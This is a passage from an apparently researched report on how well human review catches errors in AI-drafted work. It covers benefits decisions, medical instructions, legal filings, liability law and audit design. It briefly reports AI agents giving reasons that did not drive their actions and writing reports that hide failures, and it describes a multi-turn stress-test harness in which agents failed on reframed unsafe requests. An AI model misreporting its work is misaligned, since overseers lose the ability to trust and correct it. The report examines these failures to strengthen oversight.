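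A reviewer who reads only the final letter won't see that the agent overwrote another claimant's address while preparing it. Mitchell and colleagues say that reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch agents' errors. They also warn against relying on an agent's own account of its work, since agents can give reasons that didn't drive their actions and write reports that hide failures. When several agents work together, one may fail to pass on information that another needs, and the mistake then spreads through later steps.

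Many agents ask the user for permission before they act. If the requests come often and are nearly always harmless, people stop reading them closely, which researchers call approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced programmers who trust an agent to follow its plan and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts are reasonable for someone with a deadline, but they fail when the agent departs from the plan or the tests miss a fault.

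The office could ask for approval only before steps that are hard to undo, such as paying money, deleting a record or sending a letter. With two such steps per decision, the reviewer would have 100 approvals a day and 4.8 minutes for each. This is a much better use of her time, but she can't judge a payment from its amount alone, so the software has to show her which records and rules the agent used to calculate it. Someone also has to check a sample of the steps that go through without approval, in case the list of risky steps is incomplete.

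### How an organisation could keep up

Defenders of review can fairly blame these failures on management and argue that better staffing, tools and selection would prevent many of them. The benefits office figures support this argument, since seven reviewers could do the checking that one couldn't. The known failures are also weak evidence of how often review succeeds. A lawyer who catches an invented case before filing doesn't appear in Charlotin's database, and newspapers have little reason to investigate an insurer whose doctors read the files.

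Tools help most with errors that a computer can catch by looking something up. Hicks describes legal mistakes ranging from invented cases to arguments that quietly hurt the client. Free Law Project, which published her article, offers free tools for checking AI's work against court records. Software can check within seconds whether a case exists and whether its text contains a quotation. Such a check should have flagged all three quotations in Howe's brief. Discovering that *Washington* had gone the other way would have required interpreting the decision. A lawyer who knows the client's situation has to judge whether an argument damages that client.

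If such tools cut a proper check in the benefits office from six minutes to three, four reviewers could handle 500 decisions. This saves time only if the reviewers spend those three minutes on what the software can't judge. A reviewer who takes a green tick beside a citation to mean that the whole paragraph is sound still has automation bias, but toward the checking software instead of the language model.

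Selective checking saves more time. The lone reviewer with 500 drafts could spend ten minutes on each of the 40 that could do the most harm, and the last 80 minutes checking ten others chosen at random. She will correct very few errors through the random checks. If 5% of the remaining 460 drafts are wrong, 23 contain an error, and she will come across one about every two days. But after 20 working days she will have checked 200 randomly chosen drafts, enough to estimate roughly how many errors are getting through, provided that she catches the ones she sees. If there are too many, the office can add reviewers or stop using the system for those cases.

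This is no longer strictly mandatory review, because 450 decisions a day take effect unread. It also depends on picking the right 40, which Relins and Birks doubt anyone can do in advance. Still, it is more honest than having her sign all 500, and it protects people better than having her spend 58 seconds on each.

### Records that would reveal failing review

Most organisations can easily count how many cases a reviewer clears, but the count rewards speed. The time between opening a draft and signing it is more informative, especially with a record of whether the reviewer opened the source. That would expose doctors who sign 50 denials in ten seconds. It wouldn't expose Howe, who had the file open for hours, so an organisation also needs records of what its reviewers find:

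- how many deliberate errors they catch in their ordinary queue, on busy days as well as quiet ones
- how many errors a second reader finds in a random sample of approved work, without knowing who approved it
- how many people appeal or complain, how many of them win, and how many could have appealed
- how well reviewers do on cases they handle without AI, compared with a year earlier
- how many staff hours each finished case takes, including corrections, compared with the time before AI.

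The last figure shows whether the system still saves time when professionals actually review its output. The fourth can reveal that reviewers are losing skill, which the other figures may not show until an unusual case comes up.

Planted errors are the most direct test, but the organisation must remove every one before it takes effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% on quiet days to 40% on busy ones, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 97 planted errors for each kind of day. An office that added five a day to a queue of 500 would have enough after 20 quiet days and 20 busy ones.

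## Whom the two safeguards do not reach

Closed data and professional review bind only the organisations that adopt them and the professionals required by law or a regulator to use them. They don't bind members of the public who use a model without a professional, people who intend harm, or, in practice, staff who use tools their employer hasn't approved. A hospital can put its model behind a firewall and time its reviewers, for example, but those rules don't apply to a patient who types her symptoms into a chatbot at home.

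### Advice with no professional present

KFF (2026), an American health research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March. In the past year, 29% had used AI for information or advice about their physical health and 16% about their mental health. About 9% had talked through personal mental health worries with it. Only 58% of those who asked about physical health followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who asked about mental health saw a mental health professional. In a June poll, KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

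JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports a British survey from the winter of 2025–26. Of 1,428 people with a legal dispute in the previous two years, 16.3% had asked a chatbot for "help, information, or advice" about it. Some also wanted comfort because they were frightened of a hearing or of losing their job. Only 6% of the chatbot users relied on a chatbot alone, but the other sources people used could be friends or a search engine. About 34% of the chatbot users had consulted a solicitor, compared with 45% of the people who hadn't used a chatbot.

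A few users arrange their own informal review. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) describes people who post a chatbot's legal advice on Reddit, where strangers point out errors. These strangers don't have to be qualified and have no duty to the user.

#### What happened when people used chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study with 1,298 British adults. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants had to choose a response and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups each used a different chatbot. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website.

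The chatbots did well when the researchers gave them the full scenario, but much of the useful information got lost once a participant was involved:

| Model | Suggested a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Suggested one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 66% |
| Llama 3 | 99% | 67% |
| Command R+ | 91% | 73% |

Fewer than 34.5% of the chatbot users' answers named a relevant condition. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of response, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

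Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. The models also suggested about two possible conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants were poor at picking the right one. Two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

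Command R+ searched the web before answering, and its users did no better than the rest, so access to sources didn't fix the problem. However, the study used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also not ill. The control group could consult good websites, so the result shows that these chatbots were no better than an ordinary search, but not how they compare with having no help.

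In law, the best recent evidence covers the advice chatbots give, not its results for the people who receive it. Most American states let anyone give general legal information but allow only a licensed lawyer to apply the law to a particular person's situation. Escher, Elliott and colleagues turned 65 court cases about people who broke this rule into conversations with 23 chatbots in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026). About 58% of the replies contained advice that the rule reserves for lawyers, and newer models gave it more often. The prompts asked for such advice, so the 58% doesn't estimate how often chatbots give it in ordinary use. Another language model labelled the replies, and it agreed with the two human labellers less than they agreed with each other.

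Four lawyers each read ten conversations and found the same problem that the medical study found, which is that chatbots often don't ask for relevant facts. For example, they didn't ask car accident victims about neurological injuries, although clients tend to mention only broken bones. They told homeowners how to stop a foreclosure sale without finding out whether delay would help them. Chatbots suggested seeing a lawyer in 81% of replies, but less often after the first message. Escher and colleagues say that newer models refer people to lawyers less often, but that trend could be due to chance (*p* = 0.077).

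Whether the rule applies to chatbots is still unsettled. In *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law by advising a claimant and drafting her court papers. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT is a tool, not a "person".

A clear rule may not help if nobody enforces it. In the European Union and the United States, software that offers to diagnose illness generally needs approval as a medical device. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) lists 16 health applications built on language models, including several that suggest diagnoses to the public. None of the 16 had that approval. One had an estimated five million downloads. When a tester described chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight, its "AI Doctor" suggested jet lag and did not mention a blood clot in the lung.

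### Staff who use tools nobody approved

If a law firm's approved assistant is slow and answers only from the firm's own library, lawyers will be tempted to use the chatbots on their phones, which answer any question immediately. The temptation grows as the firm restricts the library further. In the 2024 test of legal tools, the tool with the smallest collection gave incomplete answers to 62% of questions. If lawyers retyped a quarter of those questions into a consumer chatbot, about 15% of all their questions would leave the firm's control.

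Both safeguards fail when a junior colleague drafts a document with an unapproved chatbot on a personal phone. The firm's firewall doesn't cover the phone, so the client's details reach a provider that has no contract with the firm. A partner who believes the junior colleague wrote the draft may not look for invented cases. If the firm has measured how many errors its reviewers catch, it did so on drafts from the approved system, and the results may not apply to this one.

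Staff can also use an unapproved tool without meaning to, because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. The adviser in the *Horleston* case thought this had happened to him.

Figures on the prevalence of unapproved use are poor. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) cites research in which 15% of law firms warned against unauthorised use. Straight Arrow's *ChatGPT told him he wouldn’t face charges. Then came the arrest warrant* cites a 2026 industry report in which 69% of legal professionals used AI in their practice and 60% of firms lacked guidance on using it properly. Neither source measures unapproved use, because the first covers what employers tell their staff and the second counts approved and unapproved tools together. In a firm without guidance, "unapproved" may not have a clear meaning.

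A useful survey would include the question, "In the past month, have you put work material into an AI tool that your employer does not provide?" It would have to be anonymous, since someone could lose her job for answering truthfully, and it would need a separate question about AI summaries in search results. It should also include a question about why people use outside tools. If most say the approved tool is too slow, a faster one will probably protect clients better than another warning.

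### People who intend harm

Closed data and review improve the work of anyone who uses them, including criminals. A fraudster impersonating a company's finance director can run a model on his own computer, so that no provider sees his requests. He can have it answer from a closed collection of stolen emails, which gives his messages real names and invoice numbers. He can then review each message before sending it to make sure it is convincing.

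A law requiring review by a qualified professional would not stop a fraudster, since he is already willing to break the law against fraud. A propagandist could even comply with a badly written rule by hiring a reviewer who approves of the lies.

A developer also cannot take back a model it has published. Escher and colleagues studied how older chatbots behaved using 17 models with published weights, each with more than a million downloads. The website that hosts the files keeps earlier versions even after a developer updates them. Cost somewhat limits who can run these models. One of them, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, was too large at full precision for the researchers' university computers, so they paid to use it through an outside service. A criminal can do the same, or use a smaller model, which may be good enough to write a false invoice.

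Inside an institution, the two measures can still restrict an employee who wants to misuse its system. Take a clerk who plans to write to customers and ask them to pay into her own bank account. The institution can:

- have the search software refuse her any customer file she has no reason to open
- give the assistant no means of sending letters or email by itself
- require a second person to compare the account number with the official record before a letter goes out
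- record who changes the documents in the collection, so that she can't quietly replace the official number.

The third limit works only if someone other than the clerk does the review. She then needs an accomplice or a careless colleague, and the experiments on review suggest that careless colleagues are common. She can also photograph a customer's record and finish the fraud at home. These limits make it harder to misuse the institution's own system and leave evidence of misuse, but they don't protect customers from a fraudster who never worked there.

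### What it would cost to require review for everyone

The United States has roughly 270 million adults. If the 29% who use AI for health information every month each asked one question a month, and a doctor spent five minutes checking each answer, the checks would take about 6.5 million hours a month, the full working time of about 40,000 doctors. Few people could pay for this or would wait days for a reply, so a universal review rule would in effect ban most health advice from chatbots.

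As a lighter alternative to professional review, courts have tried making people vouch for their own documents. In Ontario, parties must certify that every case cited in their written arguments is authentic. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, found 111 Canadian decisions that mention fictitious cases, 87 of them involving people without lawyers. Zheng points out that someone who doesn't know that AI invents cases will sign the certificate in good faith. The certificate therefore works as a form of review only when the person signing knows how to check the cases. Zheng is building a citation checker, so he has an interest in the problem, but his argument is sound.

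#### The case for restricting unreviewed advice

A migrant who files the wrong form on a chatbot's advice may alert officials who want to deport her, and she can't undo that mistake. A lawyer who gave the same advice would owe her duties of competence and confidentiality, and she could complain to a regulator. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* reports that people in England and Wales who use an AI tool directly may have no clear way to complain. In its survey of 1,000 adults, human oversight at all times was one of five protections that respondents would not give up.

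The lawyers in the audit worried that a chatbot's confidence and its readiness to draft documents would discourage users from seeking professional help. In Straight Arrow's article, a New Jersey defence lawyer gives the example of a client who had tried to send himself money from a stranger's phone. ChatGPT assured him that he wouldn't face prosecution because the money never arrived. By the time he came to her office, there was a warrant for his arrest.

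#### The case for allowing it

Many people who use a chatbot would otherwise go without professional help, so a ban would do the least harm to those who can afford a professional. About 32% of adults in England and Wales who have a legal problem get no professional support, according to the Legal Services Board. In KFF's March poll, 19% of the people who used AI for health advice said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, as did 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000.

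The professions also have an interest in restricting competition. Escher and colleagues want authorities to enforce the rule, but they acknowledge earlier research showing that lawyers complain about unauthorised practice more often than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials see few serious injuries in a year.

The audit gives another reason to doubt that chatbots help the poorest most. Anthropic's default free model gave much less legal advice than its best paid one, so people who can't afford a lawyer may not get the model that gives more advice either. JUSTICE found that chatbot users were younger and more often employed than other people with disputes.

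#### What the courts' records show

Cohen-Sasson (2026) found in *The New Pro Se* that the share of American federal civil cases that people bring without a lawyer was stable for years, then rose from 11.3% to 16.9% after the release of ChatGPT. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, report nearly the same increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that household debt was also rising and that federal agencies had cut back on bringing cases for consumers.

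*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) finds that self-representation rose little in fields where lawyers are cheap or easy to find, and fell in social security appeals, where representatives work for capped fees. This suggests that many of the new self-represented litigants lacked an affordable lawyer, though it doesn't prove that AI brought them to court.

People who represent themselves in court get no better results than they did before AI. According to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Shah and Levy found that judges dismissed about 60% of these cases before AI and 63% since, while settlements rose from about 20% to 23% and wins stayed below 1%. Cohen-Sasson found that judges dismissed 61.1% of complaints whose style suggested AI drafting and 53.6% of the others. That difference may arise because people with weaker cases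 are more likely to use AI, and style is an unreliable sign of AI drafting.

Cohen-Sasson counts an average of 4,152 such filings a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 after. Applying Shah and Levy's dismissal rates suggests that roughly 700 more cases a quarter survive and 1,550 more fail. Supporters of access can point to the additional cases that survive, while opponents can point to the plaintiffs whose cases fail, many of whom paid a $405 filing fee, and to the people they sued.

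### A comparison that would settle it

Court records omit everyone who never filed, and medical studies usually count wrong answers rather than harm. Users' opinions don't show who was harmed either. In the KFF poll, 92% of people who asked AI about their physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, but a patient whose chatbot missed a blood clot might also be satisfied at first.

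A randomised trial could follow tenants facing eviction whom a legal aid office has had to turn away. One group would get the usual list of websites and telephone numbers. Another would also get a good current chatbot and a short lesson in using it. A third would get the chatbot plus 15 minutes with a lawyer, who would ask about missing facts and check the draft. The researchers could not stop the first group from using free chatbots, so they would have to record who did, and the trial would measure the effect of offering a chatbot.

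A year later, they would look up who had kept their home, who owed money and who had missed a deadline, including tenants who never replied to the landlord. They would report the worst outcomes separately, because an average could hide a few disasters. They would need about 1,560 tenants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in evictions from 50% to 45% at the usual 5% significance level.

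If the tenants with a chatbot kept their homes more often than those with the list, a ban on unreviewed advice would hurt the people it was meant to protect. If the tenants with a chatbot did worse, the case for restriction would be strong even though they had no lawyer. Results from the third group would show whether 15 minutes of review is worth paying for. Immigration would need its own trial, because a tenant who files a hopeless defence usually loses a home she would have lost anyway, while a migrant who files the wrong form can lose the right to stay.

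## Who is responsible when a reviewed output causes harm

When a doctor approves an AI-drafted instruction with a wrong dose, the injured patient may have claims against the doctor, her hospital and the software's provider. The doctor is usually the easiest to hold responsible, because she signed the instruction and could have corrected it. Her review can also relieve others of their duties, since some laws no longer require another safeguard once a person has checked the text.

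Suppose an AI system uses a hospital patient's record to draft his discharge instructions. The record lists methotrexate once a week for rheumatoid arthritis, but the system writes once a day. His doctor approves the instructions, he follows them, and the drug damages his bone marrow.

### What the patient has to prove

The table shows his main claims, though details differ between countries and between American states.

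| Defendant | Basis of the claim | What he has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Negligence | Her care fell below the professional standard and this injured him |
| Hospital | Responsibility for its staff | The doctor was negligent while working as its employee |
| Hospital | Its own negligence | A careful hospital would have tested the tool or allowed more time for review, and this would have prevented the injury |
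| Provider | Negligence | A careful developer would have prevented the error |
| Provider | Defective product | The software was defective and the defect injured him |

The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes the professional standard as the skill, knowledge and care that other reasonably careful and prudent physicians ordinarily exercise in similar circumstances. California lets doctors use AI but still holds them to this standard, so a doctor can't excuse a harmful dose by pointing out that software wrote it.

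The reviewing doctor could argue that most doctors would have missed the error too, as most did in the Baltimore experiment. That argument is unlikely to help her, because a careful doctor who compared the draft with the record would have seen the difference. She would have a much better defence if the record had been wrong.

A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of doctors it employs. In the United States, however, many hospital doctors are independent contractors, so the patient may have to show that the hospital itself was careless, for example by giving the doctor too little time.

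Proving that a lack of time caused the injury is hard. Suppose hurried doctors catch 30% of wrong doses, and doctors with enough time catch the same ones plus another 30%. Of every 100 wrong doses, 70 get past the hurried doctors, and more time would have stopped 30 of those 70, or 43%. Courts normally ask whether the carelessness more likely than not caused the injury, which requires a probability above 50%. The hospital could therefore win every such case, even though its staffing let through 30 extra wrong doses in every 100. Some American states avoid this result by letting patients claim compensation for a lost chance of a better outcome.

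American law is least settled on claims against the provider. These claims depend mostly on state law, and courts disagree about when software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an early ruling from 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot proceed, but only those about defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed.

The provider would probably also argue that it had told doctors to check every draft. American courts often accept a similar argument from drug makers, who can meet their duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor. It is unclear whether courts will extend this rule to AI drafts.

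### Europe's new rules on defective software

Patients in the European Union get a stronger claim against providers from 9 December 2026. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product and makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable for the harm it causes, even if nobody was careless. The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service on or after that date. A 1985 directive still covers earlier products, so it would apply to a drafting tool sold in 2025 unless a later update changed the tool substantially.

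Only individuals can claim, not companies, although an heir or insurer can take over a person's claim. The directive covers losses from death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work, and the loss of data not used for work. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't qualify on their own. The methotrexate patient could therefore claim, but a client who lost money because his solicitor relied on an invented case could not.

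The patient could sue the company that made the drafting tool, and also the developer of the language model inside it if the model was defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, he could sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

A hospital that develops its own tool can count as a manufacturer too, even if public funds pay for its services. Building an assistant in-house may therefore protect patients' data but expose the hospital to claims that an outside provider would otherwise face. If the hospital built it on a free, open-source model released outside any commercial activity, an injured patient couldn't sue that model's developer under the directive.

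#### How the directive eases proof

The patient still has to prove the defect, his injury and the link between them. Several rules make this easier, though the provider can try to rebut each presumption:

- Once he has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, he can ask the court to order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. If the provider doesn't comply, the court presumes that the software was defective.
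- The court also presumes a defect if the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
- If he has established a defect and his injury is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, he need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

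According to the recitals (explanatory paragraphs) at the front of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a claimant needn't explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show that proof is excessively difficult. The presumption based on safety rules may take longer to become useful, because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems won't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

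#### Two defences the provider may try

The provider may first argue that the wrong dose was information, which the recitals exclude from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice used similar reasoning when it held that a newspaper was not a defective product, even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes.

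The patient can answer that a newspaper prints the same advice for everyone, whereas this software processed his record and got the result wrong. The recitals expressly count AI systems as products and recognise that software can cause damage when it runs. His argument seems stronger, but courts have not yet decided the point.

The provider's second defence is that it sold the tool for use only with a doctor's review. But under the recitals, a warning alone doesn't make a defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes lapses in a user's concentration. In experiments, doctors often miss errors, so a provider could hardly argue that a doctor missing this one was unforeseeable.

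If the software was defective, the doctor's mistake doesn't reduce what the provider owes the patient, and the provider can't exclude that liability by contract. The provider may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital, depending on national law and their contract. The hospital should check who bears the cost of claims before it buys the tool.

#### Claims based on carelessness

The patient can't use these rules to prove that the doctor or hospital was careless. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make some fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025, so national law still decides the patient's negligence claims. As Wachter and colleagues read it, the directive might not have covered his case anyway, because the doctor had approved the output.

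### When the nearest person takes the blame

The law can hold several parties liable at once, but public blame often falls on one person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator who had little control takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

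One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct gauge for this water, so the operators judged its level from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the remaining pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe involved in the accident and had kept the reactor running. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that blaming them alone hides the part played by designers, managers and regulators.

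The methotrexate doctor could end up in a similar position. A medical board can discipline her but not a software company. Her name is on the instruction, but the patient's papers don't mention the manager who set her workload or the engineer who tested the model.

The reply is that a professional who chose the tool and signed the work should answer for it. The correct dose was in the record, so the doctor had accurate information, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island. Patients rely on her signature, and she would have less reason to read drafts carefully if she could blame the software. Some doctors agree. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* expected that a psychiatrist who simply trusted the machine would still be at fault if a patient died.

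This reply is convincing for a doctor in her own practice who picked the tool and sets her own pace. It is weaker if the hospital chose the tool and gave her 58 seconds per draft, because the threat of punishment may make her concentrate harder but can't give her time to open the record. A fair way to judge her is to ask whether she had the evidence, time, competence and authority to catch this particular error. If she did, she deserves much of the blame; otherwise, most of it belongs to the people who designed the review, and a court or regulator should ask them to explain it.

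### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

Legal scholars had expected doctors to face more liability if they followed unusual advice from an AI system. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this on 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Each read one of four versions of a case about the dose of a chemotherapy drug (Relias Media, *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*). The AI system recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The doctor's choice harmed the patient in every version.

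Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting standard advice than for rejecting it, according to Medical Xpress's *Potential jurors favor artificial intelligence* (2021). When the advice was nonstandard, rejecting it did not protect the doctor.

Jurors still might not excuse the methotrexate doctor, because she overlooked a mistake, whereas the doctors in the experiment made a choice about the AI's advice. Stremitzer also told Relias Media that real verdicts depend on expert testimony and on how jurors interact.

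Studies of radiology come closer to her situation because they involve a doctor who missed something. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes an experiment by Grayson Baird's team in which people blamed a radiologist more for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it. Telling them how often the AI was wrong reduced this effect. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes related work by the same team, in which mock jurors were less likely to find a radiologist liable if she had agreed with the AI.

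These attitudes give doctors a reason to defer to AI even when they doubt it. Let *q* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *A* the liability a doctor expects if she accepts wrong advice, and *R* the liability she expects if she rejects right advice. She reduces her own legal risk by accepting whenever

*qA* < (1 − *q*)*R*

If jurors punish a reviewer equally for accepting wrong advice and for rejecting correct advice, she should accept advice that is more likely right than wrong. If they punish rejecting correct advice twice as heavily, she is legally safer accepting advice until its chance of error reaches two-thirds. A patient who would suffer equally from either mistake would want her to reject the advice once that chance passed one-half. The twofold difference is only an illustration, but any difference in that direction encourages her to defer to the model.

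How a doctor uses AI also matters to jurors. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a mock case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged, and a drug given for a suspected stroke made the bleeding worse. Participants sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint that appears to cover the same experiment, reports 282 participants.

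Double reading may protect a hospital in court without making its patients safer. Schlicker and colleagues and Everett and colleagues found that accuracy did not improve overall when people judged a case before seeing the AI's answer.

In some countries, liability depends on court-appointed experts rather than jurors. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked whether the American pattern extends to those legal systems. Hospitals in those countries shouldn't base their rules on what American mock jurors think.

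### When review removes another duty

Some rules treat human review as a substitute for another safeguard. If the review is merely nominal, the public may end up with neither.

#### Medical software in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps doctors choose treatments. A 2016 law excludes some of this software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document from January, explains the agency's reading of the four conditions. The software must:

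- not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace
- display, analyse or print medical information
- support a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment
- enable her to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The FDA gives the example of software that gathers medication needs and care instructions to help a professional prepare discharge papers. The methotrexate tool could therefore fall outside device regulation if it met all four conditions, but it would be a device if it gave the same recommendations directly to patients. The doctor's role is part of the reason the provider may not need FDA clearance or approval before selling the tool.

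To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe the software's method, data and test results in plain language, identify its sources, and flag missing patient information. The agency excludes software for urgent decisions because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. It also expects automation bias to be worse under time pressure. The National Law Review warns that many health care settings could count as "time-critical", so this exclusion may cover a lot of software.

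The 2026 guidance is more lenient about software that gives one recommendation instead of a list. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the conditions. This makes the professional's review more important, because the software shows no alternatives to compare. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) does not treat the change as a fundamental move towards deregulation.

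The condition's weakness is that it covers the software's intended use and design, not the review that takes place. A hospital can give a doctor less than a minute to make a decision about weekly methotrexate, even though the decision isn't urgent. Her review also can't replace evidence about how often the software fails, because she can see that one draft gives the wrong dose but can't tell from it that the same fault affects one draft in 200.

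The FDA says that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation. A stronger rule would require developers to plant errors in these tests and publish the share that doctors catch at a normal working pace. Without such evidence, a doctor's chance to review the output is not a good enough reason to skip an independent check of software that can cause serious injury.

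#### Notices to patients in California

California's Assembly Bill 3030, passed in 2024, requires clinics and hospitals to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health. According to AGORA's *California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)*, the message must also explain how to reach a human. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message.

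The law doesn't define an adequate review. Many doctors in the Baltimore experiment sent faulty drafts unedited. If they had read those drafts first, a clinic could argue that this counted as review and that its patients needed no notice. The methotrexate patient would then be told the wrong dose without the notice that might have led him to check it against the label on the box.

The privacy organisation FPF welcomes the law's encouragement of human involvement. The exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone read each message. If every message carried a notice, patients could also learn to ignore notices, or to distrust text that a doctor has checked carefully.

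These reasons support dropping the AI label after a good review, but not the contact details. A patient confused about his dose needs a phone number regardless of who wrote the instruction, and including one takes almost no effort. The present wording is too weak to justify removing both the label and the contact details.

A later California bill, AB 1979, would set a higher standard than "read and reviewed". Its April 2026 version would require clinics and hospitals to ensure that a licensed professional exercises "independent professional judgment" when approving a clinical decision based on an AI system's output, and that no clinical decision rests solely on such output. That wording still doesn't guarantee the professional enough time. Staff at the Medical Board of California called the bill's goal laudable but recommended no position on the bill.

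#### Published text in the European Union

Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires organisations to disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They need not do so if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

If the hospital published an article about arthritis drugs with the same wrong dose, the reviewer could be a press officer, because the exemption doesn't require medical knowledge. That review is poor protection against a dosing error, but so is the label it replaces, which would show readers who or what wrote the article but not that the dose was wrong.

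The requirement that someone hold editorial responsibility is more useful because it gives an injured reader someone to sue. The reader might still have to prove carelessness under national law, since the Court of Justice's newspaper ruling would make a product liability claim over a published article difficult. The exemption is a reasonable exchange for most public-interest text, but for medical instructions it should require a reviewer who is competent to check the dose.

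## How other accountability measures compare

A claimant whose benefits office underpays her by $40 a month rarely has reason to sue, though a patient injured by a wrong dose may. The claimant depends on measures that prevent the mistake, find it or let her challenge it cheaply. Automatic checks and thorough testing of a narrow system can take over part of a reviewer's work on individual cases. Most other measures only show how often mistakes get through, so her payment stays wrong unless someone acts on the results.

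The measures also differ in whether they work before or after someone loses money, who pays for them, and what evidence they leave.

### Five mistakes in a benefits office

Take the benefits office that has a model draft 500 decisions a day, and suppose the drafts contain these mistakes:

- A misread payslip. The payslip shows monthly wages of $1,200, but the draft says $2,100.
- A misapplied rule. The draft cuts a benefit and cites a real rule that doesn't allow the cut.
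- Missing rent. A claimant reported her rent on page 90 of a long file, and the draft leaves it out.
- An undeclared job. A claimant cleans houses for cash and never mentions it.
- An outdated manual. The office's manual gives last year's income limit, so the draft refuses a family that now qualifies.

The undeclared job and the outdated manual would mislead a human caseworker too.

### Testing and approval before use

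The office can test the model on past claims before sending any letters. Outsiders should ideally run this test, because vendors can overstate their tools' accuracy, as the 2024 test of legal research tools showed.

Tests are easier to design for a narrow task because good performance is easier to define, as Freyer and colleagues argue for health applications. They also want any clinical trials to be prospective and blinded. The office could do something similar by running the model on new claims for a month without showing staff its drafts. Assessors would then score the drafts and the staff's decisions without knowing which was which.

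Past cases are a weak test for an agent that talks to people and uses tools, because it may fail only after several exchanges. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes software that puts an agent under pressure over many turns. A human expert defines the risks and the scoring rules. Models then conduct the conversation, score the full record and identify the exchange where the agent went wrong. In the paper's experiments, strong agents failed only in particular ways, such as when someone reframed an unsafe request. Bousetouane works for the company that develops the software, and models do the scoring, so an office that uses it should have people check some of the scores.

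Testing reveals little about rare mistakes. If one draft in 1,000 has a particular fault, a test on 500 cases has about a 61% chance of containing no example (0.999⁵⁰⁰). At that rate, an office that issues 500 decisions a day would send out a faulty one every two days on average.

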